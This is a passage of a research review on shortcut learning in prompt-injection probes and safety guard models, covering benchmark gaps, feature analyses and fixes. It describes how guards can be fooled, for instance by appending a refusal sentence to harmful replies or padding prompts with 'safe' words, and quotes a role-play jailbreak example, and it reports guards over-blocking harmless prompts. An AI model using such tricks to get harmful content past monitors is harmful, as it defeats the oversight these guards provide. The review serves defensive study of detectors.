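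Some of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold. Fomin counted a text as malicious if it scored above 0.5, but the best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. A probe that catches no InjecAgent attacks at 0.5 might still score them above most benign texts. Similarly, the pooled AUC falls if one of the 17 probes gives lower scores than the others, even if that probe ranks its own texts perfectly. But some probes do rank texts poorly within a dataset. Among the six datasets with both malicious and benign texts, the AUC within a dataset ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA.

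Two other details probably make the LODO results look slightly too good. Fomin chose the layer for three of the models by its LODO accuracy, so the test data influenced the choice. Also, 10.5% of the texts, all of them benign, have an exact copy in another dataset, so a left-out dataset is not always entirely new.

### Features that people can read

Individual activations are hard to interpret, so Fomin also trained probes on features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original activations. The conversion is

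z = σ(W h + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are learned numbers, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder turns 4,096 activations into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active on a typical token. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Ideally, each feature represents one concept.

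In Fomin's example of a jailbreak, the user asks the model to play "ARIA", an AI from a universe without restrictions, and explain how to make "energetic materials". Each feature contributes its activation times its weight in the probe to the score. The largest contribution, 15.9, comes from a feature for toxic role-play, and a feature for chemistry and explosives adds 3.2, which both make sense for this prompt. But the third largest, 10.8, comes from a feature labelled "Non-English/encoding", and features for garbled and multilingual text are also in the top ten, although the prompt is in ordinary English. Either these labels are wrong or the probe relies on something that has little to do with this attack.

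The autoencoder also loses information. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe on its features had an AUC of 0.838 under LODO, compared with 0.912 for the probe on raw activations. On Gemma, the probe on autoencoder features did better, with an accuracy of 76.2% compared with 68.3% for raw activations. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that the usual way of training autoencoders encourages shortcuts, which would explain why probes on their features often do badly on new kinds of data. Fomin measured the 8.4-point gap on raw activations but analysed shortcut features using autoencoder features, so the two results describe different probes.

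### The retention score

Fomin's test for a shortcut feature is whether its weight shrinks when one dataset is left out of training. If w_j is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out, the retention score is

r_j = min over i of w_j(−i) / w_j

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 0.3 when Mosscap is left out, and at least 1.8 when any other single dataset is left out. Its retention is 0.3/2.0 = 0.15, so the probe relies on it mainly because of Mosscap. A feature whose weight barely changes, whichever dataset is left out, has a retention close to 1. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

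By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The Llama share depends heavily on the cut-off. It falls to 14% if only features below 0.3 count as shortcuts, and rises to 56% if the cut-off is 0.7. It also rises from 25% among the top 20 features to 43% among the top 200.

Fomin divides the 14 shortcuts by how much more often they are active on malicious texts than on benign ones. Eight are "pure" shortcuts, with a ratio below 1.5. They identify a dataset but do little to separate attacks from other texts. The other six are "context-dependent". They look like real signs of an attack because they are active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious texts, but their weight depends on one dataset. One kept only 3% of its weight without Jayavibhav. This division is even less stable than the total number of shortcuts.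 With a dividing line of 1.0, 11 of the 14 are context-dependent, and with a line of 2.0 only one is.

A feature can have a low retention score even if its link to the label is not an accident of data collection. Six of the low-retention features depended on Mosscap, the benchmark's only large collection of password-extraction attempts. If one of the six represents requests for a secret password, its weight will fall when Mosscap is left out, even though it is good evidence of an attack. The call to raid in the invented example posed the same problem.

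Like the LODO test, the score can miss shortcuts that several datasets share. For example, OpenOrca, Dolly and 10k Prompts all contain ordinary instructions, so a feature for the style of those instructions would probably keep most of its weight when any one of the three datasets was left out.

Fomin proposes multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention score to improve explanations of a probe's decisions. This changed the 20 most important features for 98.1% of 1,000 texts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that replaced them. But that difference follows almost automatically from the multiplication, and nobody has yet tested whether people find the new explanations more accurate.

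### Information gain in stable and shortcut features

Fomin compared stable features with shortcuts on other measures to check that retention identifies useful features. The average information gain about the malicious label was 0.048 for stable features and 0.020 for shortcuts. Stable features were also active at more similar rates on malicious texts from different datasets, with a consistency of 0.454, compared with 0.146 for shortcuts, where 1 would mean identical rates.

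Lui and Baldwin had to subtract the domain term because many n-grams were informative about both language and domain. Here the shortcuts are, on average, less informative about the label, and selecting by information gain alone would remove some of them. But it would probably keep many of the context-dependent ones, which are the most misleading.

Fomin did not compare the features' information gain about the source, so it is unknown how an LD score would rank them. Because so many of the sources contain only one class, the score would probably also be negative for features that are real signs of an attack.

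### Seven attempted fixes

Fomin tried six interventions on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma. The table gives the change in LODO performance over all datasets.

| Intervention | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Adversarial training against a dataset classifier | +0.4 |
| Balancing malicious and benign texts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Weighting texts by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
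| Giving each kind of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Weighting texts by 1/(dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Projecting out 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |

Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap, but that gap is in AUC. The changes appear to be in accuracy, since the paper also reports them for datasets that contain only malicious prompts, where AUC is undefined. On either scale, the interventions recovered little of the loss. Accuracy fell by an average of 14 points on the six datasets with official test sets, and the best intervention recovered less than one point.

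Adversarial training gave unstable results. It raised accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered it on Mosscap by 9, and Fomin found no settings that both improved the overall result and gave similar results from run to run. The search was not exhaustive, and Fomin does not claim that none exist.

The most informative failure was the projection, which lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Fomin trained a classifier to recognise the 17 datasets, found the 16 directions in the activations that it relied on most, and removed them before training the probe. As a control, Fomin removed 16 random directions instead, which changed accuracy by an average of −0.02 points over ten repeats, so the loss came from removing those particular directions. The original probe had also placed 9.2% of its weight in them, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore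 also helps to identify attacks.

Accuracy changed much more on some individual datasets than it did overall. It rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, from 71.4% to about 93%, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, from 98.9% to about 65%. Both datasets consist entirely of prompt injections. Accuracy on LLMail may have risen because its attacks are formatted as emails, and the 10,000 Enron emails in the training data are all benign. Removing the directions for email formatting would stop the probe from treating that formatting as a sign of safety. InjecAgent's tool definitions may have helped the probe catch attacks until the projection removed that signal. Fomin did not test either explanation.

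Adversarial training and the projection, two of Fomin's seven attempts, both aim for overall invariance. Fomin did not test within-class erasure, Group DRO or invariant risk minimisation. Those methods would have had little usable data, though, because only six of the 17 sources contain both classes.

### Do shortcuts cause the gap?

Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features on Llama-3.1-8B, and the average AUC over the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Removing the features should have improved performance on unseen datasets if they were responsible for the gap, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause it.

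The result also doesn't show that the 14 features were harmless. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, and many others could carry the same information about the source, just as formatting and wording both revealed the source in Mansour and Heckel's experiments. Fomin thinks that other features made up for the missing ones. Some of the 14 may also have been useful evidence found in only one dataset, so that removing the whole set did as much harm as good.

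*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed 50 autoencoder features in an experiment on another task. This changed 32.7% of a probe's predictions when the probe received activations rebuilt by the autoencoder, but only 2.1% when it received the raw activations, which contained a lot of information that the autoencoder had failed to capture. If the same is true of malicious prompts, removing autoencoder features reveals little about why the probe on raw activations loses 8.4 points.

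Fomin left out all the datasets in one category at a time to estimate how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar kinds of attack. When LODO leaves out AdvBench, the probe still trains on harmful requests from HarmBench, whereas the leave-one-category-out test excludes both datasets from training.

| Category left out | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
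| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign texts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The figures for single datasets differ by a few points from the averages in the earlier table. LODO lowered the probe's pooled AUC by 8.4 points, and leaving out whole categories lowered it by another 2.8.

For jailbreaks and indirect injections, training on the other datasets in the category barely helped. A probe trained on two collections of indirect injections was less than one point better at catching those in a third than a probe trained on none. On LLMail it was 9.9 points worse, another case of negative transfer. This could be because the probe mostly learned to recognise individual datasets, or because the datasets in a category contain very different attacks. For example, BIPIA's injections are in emails, code and tables, while InjecAgent's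 are in the outputs of software tools. The test can't separate the two explanations.

For harmful requests, by contrast, accuracy fell by 26.5 points without the second dataset, so the probe had learned something from AdvBench that applied to HarmBench, or the reverse. Fomin notes that the two datasets are close together in the model's activations, but under LODO the probe still caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench.

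These results suggest that much of the gap comes from differences between datasets, since losing a whole category lowers performance much less than losing the first dataset. They do not show how much of the gap is due to formatting, different attacks or different labelling rules. Measuring that requires pairs of texts that differ in only one of these respects.

### Responses and similar tests

Other papers soon cited Fomin's result. *GuardNet* (2026), for example, treats the 8.4-point gap as a warning about standard benchmarks. As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication, and the closest evidence comes from tests on other detectors.

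In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested a commercial detector on 16 public benchmarks, with leave-one-dataset-out as a routine check. Its F1 in cross-validation was about 98.6%, but flagging every text would have scored 84.4% because most of the texts are attacks. The detector scored far below the average on one left-out benchmark, which they attribute to that benchmark's unusual role-playing structure.

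In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors released by other companies. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign texts in one dataset, then kept it fixed. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. This range resembles the one in Fomin's results, but Biswas did not control the detectors' training data, so his test can't show how leaving a dataset out of training would affect a detector.

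### Matched examples

Several studies in 2026 compared attacks with harmless texts that shared their format. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested a probe on the activations of a model that operates web pages from screenshots. The probe separated screenshots with inserted malicious banners from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998. When the same banner contained gibberish instead, in the same place and font, the probe could not reliably distinguish it from the malicious one, so it may have detected little more than the presence of a banner. This comparison used only 20 examples of each kind of banner, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

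In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) ran a much larger version on six open models. They used AgentDojo, a simulator in which an AI agent uses software tools for banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. In the usual test, a probe must distinguish moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in attacked conversations. These moments also differ in other ways, because injections arrive at predictable points and make the tool's output longer.

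Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe only the position in the conversation and the length of the text. It had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on applications also in the training data, close to the 0.97 to 1.00 of ordinary probes. When they compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection, this classifier's AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

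To fix this, they added such twins to the training data, along with "look-alikes" that put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, and attacks without that formatting. The table shows what the same kind of classifier flagged with and without these additions, as a median over the six models.

| Texts flagged | Familiar applications, usual data | Familiar applications, matched data | New applications, usual data | New applications, matched data |
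|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a person | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks without the formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than Fomin's gap, because the harmless texts come from the same simulator as the attacks and often differ from them only in the injected text. It also shows that new training examples can remove a shortcut that is hard to erase from activations. The new examples work better when they closely match the attacks. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%. The additions also cut a simple word-based filter's false alarms on look-alikes in familiar applications from 81% to 4%.

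The benefits only partly carried over to other formats and applications. Kale and Vishwanath made look-alikes for one attack format. When they put harmless notices in two other formats, the improved probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. In new applications, it also missed more of the unformatted attacks. Whether this matters depends on the threshold. With a threshold set on normal traffic from the training applications, the improved probe caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and an ordinary probe caught 80%. With a threshold set on normal traffic from the new application, the improved probe caught 74% and the ordinary probe caught 87%. All the data came from one simulator that reuses the same attacker's account within each application, so even the improved probe may have learned to recognise an account number.

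Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built matched pairs on a larger scale. They found that on some public safety datasets, a probe came close to its best performance after training on only 32 labelled texts, and that the label can often be predicted from the wording alone. To build their pairs, they took harmful requests from 31 public datasets and had the language model Claude rewrite each one and write a harmless twin. For example, a request about printing passable banknotes was paired with one about printing stage money. They then put both versions inside the same jailbreak or the same injected document. Because Claude wrote both versions and the surrounding text is the same, neither the writer's style nor the format can predict the label.

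This design removes the shortcut by changing what the label means. Wu and Wei label an injected document positive only if the hidden request is harmful. Kale and Vishwanath count any injected request that departs from what the user asked for. Biswas counts a hidden instruction to translate the model's answer into another language as an attack, but it would be harmless under Wu and Wei's rule. A detector trained on one of these datasets would lose accuracy on the others even if it used no shortcut.

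## Guard models that react to wording, 2024 to 2026

Guard models label another model's prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Most of their training data lacks the protection of matched pairs like Wu and Wei's. Developers often have language models write the examples, but they prompt for harmful and harmless ones differently or get them from different models, so the phrasing can predict the label.

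### Questions and commands

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, examined the public training data of WildGuard, a guard model from 2024. Safe prompts in these data are typically questions, while harmful ones tend to be commands that start with words like "Write", "Create" or "Generate". To find the words most closely tied to each label, they used local mutual information:

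LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [ p(y|w) / p(y) ]

Local mutual information (LMI) is pointwise mutual information (PMI) multiplied by the share of all prompts that contain the word w and have the label y, so common words rank higher. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful and a word occurs only in harmful ones. Its PMI is 1 bit however rare it is, but its LMI is 0.1 if it occurs in 10% of all prompts and 0.0001 if it occurs in 0.01%.

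The five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", none of which has anything to do with safety. To test whether guards rely on such cues, Tasawong and colleagues randomly strung together some of the 100 words most typical of harmful prompts. The guard models WildGuard and NemoGuard generally flagged more of these meaningless strings as they got longer, and flagged them more often than strings of random words.

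Adding words typical of safe prompts to 683 harmful prompts also made WildGuard and NemoGuard miss more of them. WildGuard's misses rose from about 5 to up to 20, and NemoGuard's from about 40 to up to 135 (calculated from the guards' reported recall). The effect on WildGuard was small, at about 2% of the prompts. Users don't normally write strings of unconnected words, so these experiments show that the guards are sensitive to keywords, but not how many mistakes keywords cause in ordinary use.

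### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Keyword reliance can also make a guard block harmless prompts, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Tasawong and colleagues tested six guards on six benchmarks, including two, XSTest and OR-Bench, designed to expose this over-blocking. They measured recall, the share of harmful prompts that a guard flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. For WildGuard, they also calculated how much of each benign prompt consisted of words typical of safe or harmful training prompts.

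| Prompts | "Safe" words in benign prompts | "Harmful" words in benign prompts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | – | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 99.2% | 39.9% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 91.2% | 57.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 95.8% | 58.2% |
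| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 99.0% | 68.8% |

WildGuard's precision was highest on XSTest, whose benign prompts use nearly the same mix of words as the benign prompts in WildGuard's training data. On OR-Bench, where the mix is very different, WildGuard raised about three false alarms for every two correct flags. Its F1 was 56.9 there, compared with 94.8 on XSTest. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that guards are vulnerable to a shift in keywords.

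The table only partly supports this. WildGuardTest has a similar mix of words to OR-Bench, but precision on WildGuardTest was 92.6%, perhaps because it comes from the same source as the training data. Precision also depends on how many of a benchmark's prompts are harmful. The harmful prompts in XSTest contain far more "safe" words (36.2%) than "harmful" ones (13.5%), but WildGuard still caught 91.5% of these prompts. A guard that relied mainly on these keywords would have missed most of the prompts.

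Tasawong and colleagues then tried to subtract the effect of the keywords. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and ran WildGuard on the result:

adjusted score = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

Here f is the guard's score before conversion to a probability, λ depends on the share of listed words in the prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. At full strength, correcting for "harmful" words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for "safe" words raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 65.1%. The best setting raised F1 only from 79.6 to 80.8.

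A shuffled request for a bomb still contains the word "bomb", so the subtraction can remove real evidence along with the shortcut. The word penalties in abuse detection had the same problem. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that reducing reliance on shortcuts is not enough, and that training must also strengthen the intended features, such as the meaning of a prompt and the user's intent. Their experiment supports the first claim for this method. They did not test the second, but later work on intent did.

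### Probes trained on one source per class

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether access to a language model's internal activations makes probes less dependent on wording. They used the most extreme kind of training set, in which all the malicious prompts come from one dataset and all the benign ones from another. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on held-back prompts from the same two datasets.

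The baselines were naive Bayes classifiers, the kind Lui and Baldwin had used to identify languages, trained on single words and short word sequences. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. A high score on these datasets therefore requires no understanding of harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes used the same features as the baselines.

They then trained probes on benign instructions from Alpaca and malicious prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three other datasets. The table shows accuracy for two of the seven models.

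| Model | Malicious training prompts | Held-back prompts, same datasets | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

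The probes on the larger Llama model missed even more attacks. The probes may have failed because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of commands. A probe could learn that commands are benign, the opposite of the pattern in WildGuard's data, and would then miss AdvBench's harmful requests, which are also commands. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They report accuracy but not AUC, so a badly placed threshold may also account for some of the errors.

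These losses are much larger than the leave-one-dataset-out gap that Fomin found. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on many sources but not on AdvBench or HarmBench, caught 44.6% of harmful requests. Training on more sources therefore seems to help, although the two studies also used different kinds of probe.

To separate the effect of harmful content from that of sentence structure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones and leave the grammar unchanged, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model and the datasets. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless prompts, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged only 4% of those based on AdvBench, down from 79%, so the sentence pattern had a large effect. But the probe might also have passed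 rephrased harmful prompts. Without a test on those, the drop in false alarms doesn't show that rephrasing made the probe more accurate.

The probes also reacted to individual words. Their false-positive rate was 40% to 80% on the benign prompts in XSTest, which contain words such as "kill". When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on two benign and two malicious datasets. They take this as evidence that the models can recognise harm and that the weakness lies in the probes. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tested the harmless prompts with malicious sentence patterns, which had misled the probes.

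### Refusals in harmful replies

Some guards also check a language model's replies. To train these guards, developers need safe and harmful replies to the same kinds of dangerous request. They tend to get the safe replies from models trained to refuse and the harmful ones from models without that training, so a refusal phrase indicates which kind of model wrote the reply.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted how often refusals are labelled harmful in the training sets of two guard models. WildGuardMix, the training set for WildGuard, contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled harmless. In GR-Train, the training set for GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A reply can contain both a refusal and dangerous instructions, but these training sets include few or no examples of that.

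To measure the effect, Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to otherwise unchanged harmful replies. They counted a failure if a guard had flagged the original reply but passed it with at least one of three such sentences added. WildGuard failed on 37.7% of the 282 harmful replies in WildGuardTest. It had originally flagged only 67.4% of them, so the added sentences reversed more than half of its correct decisions. Three unrelated sentences caused failures on only 0.7% of the replies, and a fragment of the refusal without the refusing words caused none.

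LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data are not public, also had failure rates well above zero. Smaller versions of a guard usually failed more often than larger ones. Two guards trained on data from Aegis2 failed on about 5% of the replies, hardly more than with unrelated sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe replies that explain a danger, offer other help or change the subject, so a plain refusal is no longer the main sign of a safe reply. This may be why those two guards failed less often, but they differ from the rest in other ways too, and nobody has trained the same guard with and without the extra replies.

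Some of the guards also label whether a reply is a refusal. When an added sentence changed the verdict from harmful to harmless, this label changed to "refusal" in 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. Mistaking the reply for a refusal therefore does not explain all of the changed verdicts.

### Switching off the parts that respond to refusals

Feng and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. They gave every attention head and neuron (small working parts of the network) an on/off switch and trained only the switches, as follows:

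1. They collected 300 cases in which an added refusal had fooled the guard, and 150 ordinary replies, half of them refusals.
2. They trained the switches to divide the parts into two groups. One group had to reproduce the guard's normal labels on ordinary replies, and the other had to reproduce its mistakes.
3. They added a penalty that kept the second group small.
4. They permanently switched off the second group.

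The loss that they minimised was

L = 10 × L_normal + L_mistakes + 10 × L_size

For GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict, Feng and colleagues changed steps 1 and 2 so that both groups learned from replies with an added refusal. The procedure switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of each guard's parts. The table's false-positive rates are calculated from the F1 and recall they report for the unaltered replies in WildGuardTest, 1,406 of which are harmless.

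| Guard | Failures before | Failures after | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 11.7% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 8.5% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 18.1% | 0.4% | 5.6% | 11.9% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 6.4% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 8.9% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
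| Qwen3Guard-8B | 6.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Average | 16.4% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 5.8% |

The average failure rate fell by 79%. Feng and colleagues describe normal performance as broadly preserved, because average F1 fell only from 75.3 to 75.0. But that average obscures two larger changes. Recall on unaltered replies rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, and the false-positive rate rose for every guard, more than doubling for both versions of LlamaGuard3. Part of the improvement may therefore come from guards flagging more replies of every kind, which an operator could also achieve by lowering the threshold. That can't explain the result for Qwen3Guard-8B, whose failures disappeared while its false-positive rate barely changed.

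The five guards that label refusals also recognised slightly fewer genuine ones, 96.9% compared with 98.9% before.

The fix also worked on other datasets. Feng and colleagues trained the switches on WildGuardMix, and the average failure rate fell from 20.4% to 4.1% on the Aegis2 test set and from 17.0% to 4.0% on BeaverTails. But these tests used the same three refusal sentences as the training, so it is less clear how well the fix works for refusals that are worded differently.

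Fomin had removed suspected shortcut features from a probe, but it did no better on unseen datasets. Feng and colleagues had an advantage because they knew which shortcut to look for and had pairs of replies that differed only in that feature. A developer who doesn't know what a guard relies on can't build such pairs.

### Training on the user's intent

Tasawong and colleagues had called for training that strengthens the intended features, and Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tried one way of doing this in *Paved with True Intents*. They trained a classifier on part of WildGuardMix, ran it on other prompts from that dataset, and selected the difficult ones, those it gave a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. For each prompt, annotators wrote a sentence about what the user was trying to achieve and labelled the prompt as safe or harmful. The resulting dataset has 1,275 prompts,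 far fewer than most guards are trained on. The new labels matched the original ones for only 72% of the prompts, which suggests that many of the hard examples in WildGuardMix have doubtful labels.

In their most successful experiment, Ferrao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, each with some reasoning, a statement of the user's intent and a label, and training made answers with high rewards more likely. The reward was a product:

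R = R_format × R_label × R_length × R_intent

A wrong label made the whole reward zero. For the last term, another language model judged whether the stated intent matched the annotator's. On 100 examples, this judge agreed with a human expert 74% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 80% of the time.

For comparison, Ferrao and colleagues trained a second version with rewards only for the format and label. This version still had to state an intent, so the comparison measures how much rewarding a correct statement helps beyond requiring one.

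| Benchmark | Link to the training | F1, label reward | F1, label and intent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | same source as the training prompts | 87.1 | 86.3 |
| Aegis2 | another part used to choose the final version | 83.3 | 80.8 |
| ToxicChat | another part used to choose the final version | 68.5 | 74.3 |
| XSTest | none | 90.4 | 95.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | none | 79.8 | 80.9 |
| Average | | 81.8 | 83.6 |

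Four of the five benchmarks come from sources absent from the training prompts, and F1 rose on three of these four. XSTest and OpenAI Moderation are the cleanest tests because Ferrao and colleagues also did not use them to choose between versions of the model. The largest gains were on ToxicChat and XSTest. XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, so the gain there fits the idea that attention to intent reduces over-blocking.

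However, the average gain is only 1.8 points, and some of it could be chance variation in training. In a related experiment, Ferrao and colleagues repeated the training with ten different sets of comparison examples. The version they selected scored 81.2, but the average across the ten was 79.5, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

A model can also describe a prompt's intent correctly and still label the prompt by its keywords. Ferrao and colleagues found that a simpler version of their guard labelled several harmless ToxicChat prompts harmful, even though it described their intent in nearly the same way as the best version did.

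### Guards that receive a written policy

Training on intent doesn't resolve conflicts between datasets that define harm differently, such as the earlier example of insults between friends. But if a guard model receives each dataset's rule along with the text, both labels can be correct.

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, applied this idea to a guard with 3 billion parameters from the company Mistral AI. Each input has an instruction that describes the task and how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image to check. The score compares the numbers z that the network assigns to the two possible answers:

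s = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

Calvi and colleagues converted many public datasets into this format, with separate instructions for each. For example, jailbreak datasets got strict instructions and datasets about reply quality got lenient ones. Including generated examples and images, the training set had about 54 million examples. They also had a language model check the public labels and discarded examples where it disagreed. This removes some errors but may also remove difficult cases that people had labelled correctly.

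The separate instructions could introduce a new source shortcut, since their wording may identify the dataset. If nearly every text with a certain instruction is harmful, the guard could learn to answer "yes" whenever it sees that instruction. Swapping instructions between datasets would show whether this happens.

Part of the training works against such shortcuts. Calvi and colleagues paired the same harmful text with different questions. A text about arson, for example, might need "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to one about fraud. If every text appeared equally often with each answer, the text's words alone would not help predict the answer, and the guard would have to use the question as well. The training data are not that balanced, because harmless texts always get "no" when the question is about harm.

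They also generated about 4.4 million examples by having a language model rewrite safe texts into harmful ones. Each rewritten text had to fit one category of harm but not a closely related one, and came with a question about each category. Because both questions in a pair are about the same text, the pairs teach the guard to tell one kind of harm from another, but do less to teach it what is harmless. The clean twins of Kale and Vishwanath and the harmless versions of Wu and Wei instead pair harmful text with harmless text.

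To test the guard on unfamiliar policies, Calvi and colleagues wrote a new list of 52 categories of harm. Training on the public data alone gave an F1 of 61.1, and adding the generated examples raised it to 84.4. The original model answered "no" every time and was right on 37.8% of the examples, so the correct answer was "yes" for the other 62.2%. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore have an F1 of 76.7. The guard did better than that only when trained with the generated examples, and by less than eight points.

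The language models that wrote the training pairs also wrote the texts for this comparison, so the guard could have benefited from their style. For the final test, Calvi and colleagues used different language models and different starting texts. The finished guard, which combines several trained versions, had an F1 of 91.3. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which is nearly seven times as large and also receives a written policy, had an F1 of 94.1. The final test is better evidence that the guard can handle new categories and a new generator. But Calvi and colleagues report no final-test result for a version without the generated examples, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the pairs help on text from a new generator.

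On ordinary text benchmarks, the two guards tied with an average F1 of 84.9. According to the model card, republished by the hosting company FriendliAI, the smaller guard was ahead on ToxicChat (84.1 to 79.8) and behind on OpenAI Moderation (81.4 to 84.0). Calvi and colleagues kept the benchmark examples out of the training data, but this is a weaker safeguard than leaving out whole sources because other texts from the same datasets may still have been included. The guard's F1 also varied by language, at 91.4 on English prompts and 55.5 on Indonesian ones.

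Including a policy in the input doesn't guarantee that a guard will follow new rules. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard of this kind, cites evidence that guards trained on one fixed policy can overfit its rules and do worse when the policy changes. Calvi and colleagues varied the questions and instructions during training to prevent this, but ten of the twelve broad groups in their new list have counterparts among the training categories, so their tests cover new definitions of mostly familiar harms. A policy about a new kind of harm would be a harder test.

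## Misuse classifiers in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, 2025 to 2026

The companies that run large language models also train misuse classifiers that each detect one kind of danger, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The harmful texts each classifier is meant to detect are nearly all on one subject. For example, almost every text that would help someone build a biological weapon is about biology, even though almost all biology texts are harmless.

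Unlike the football words in the Waseem data, a conversation's subject is therefore real evidence of danger, as a text's source can be, but it is weak evidence. Suppose 20,000 of a million conversations are about biology, and ten of those 20,000 are dangerous. A classifier that flags every conversation about biology catches the ten dangerous ones, but it also flags 19,990 harmless ones.

### Which harmless examples to train on

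The harmless texts in a classifier's training data largely determine whether it learns more than the subject. Suppose a developer has 1,000 dangerous biology texts. The word "organism" occurs in 80% of biology texts, dangerous or not, and in no others. A phrase about weapons occurs in 40% of the dangerous texts and nowhere else. The table gives the information gain, in bits, from each term about whether a text is dangerous, for two choices of harmless texts.

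| Harmless training texts | "Organism" | Weapons phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 web texts, 20 of them about biology | 0.555 | 0.236 |
| 1,000 biology texts | 0.000 | 0.236 |

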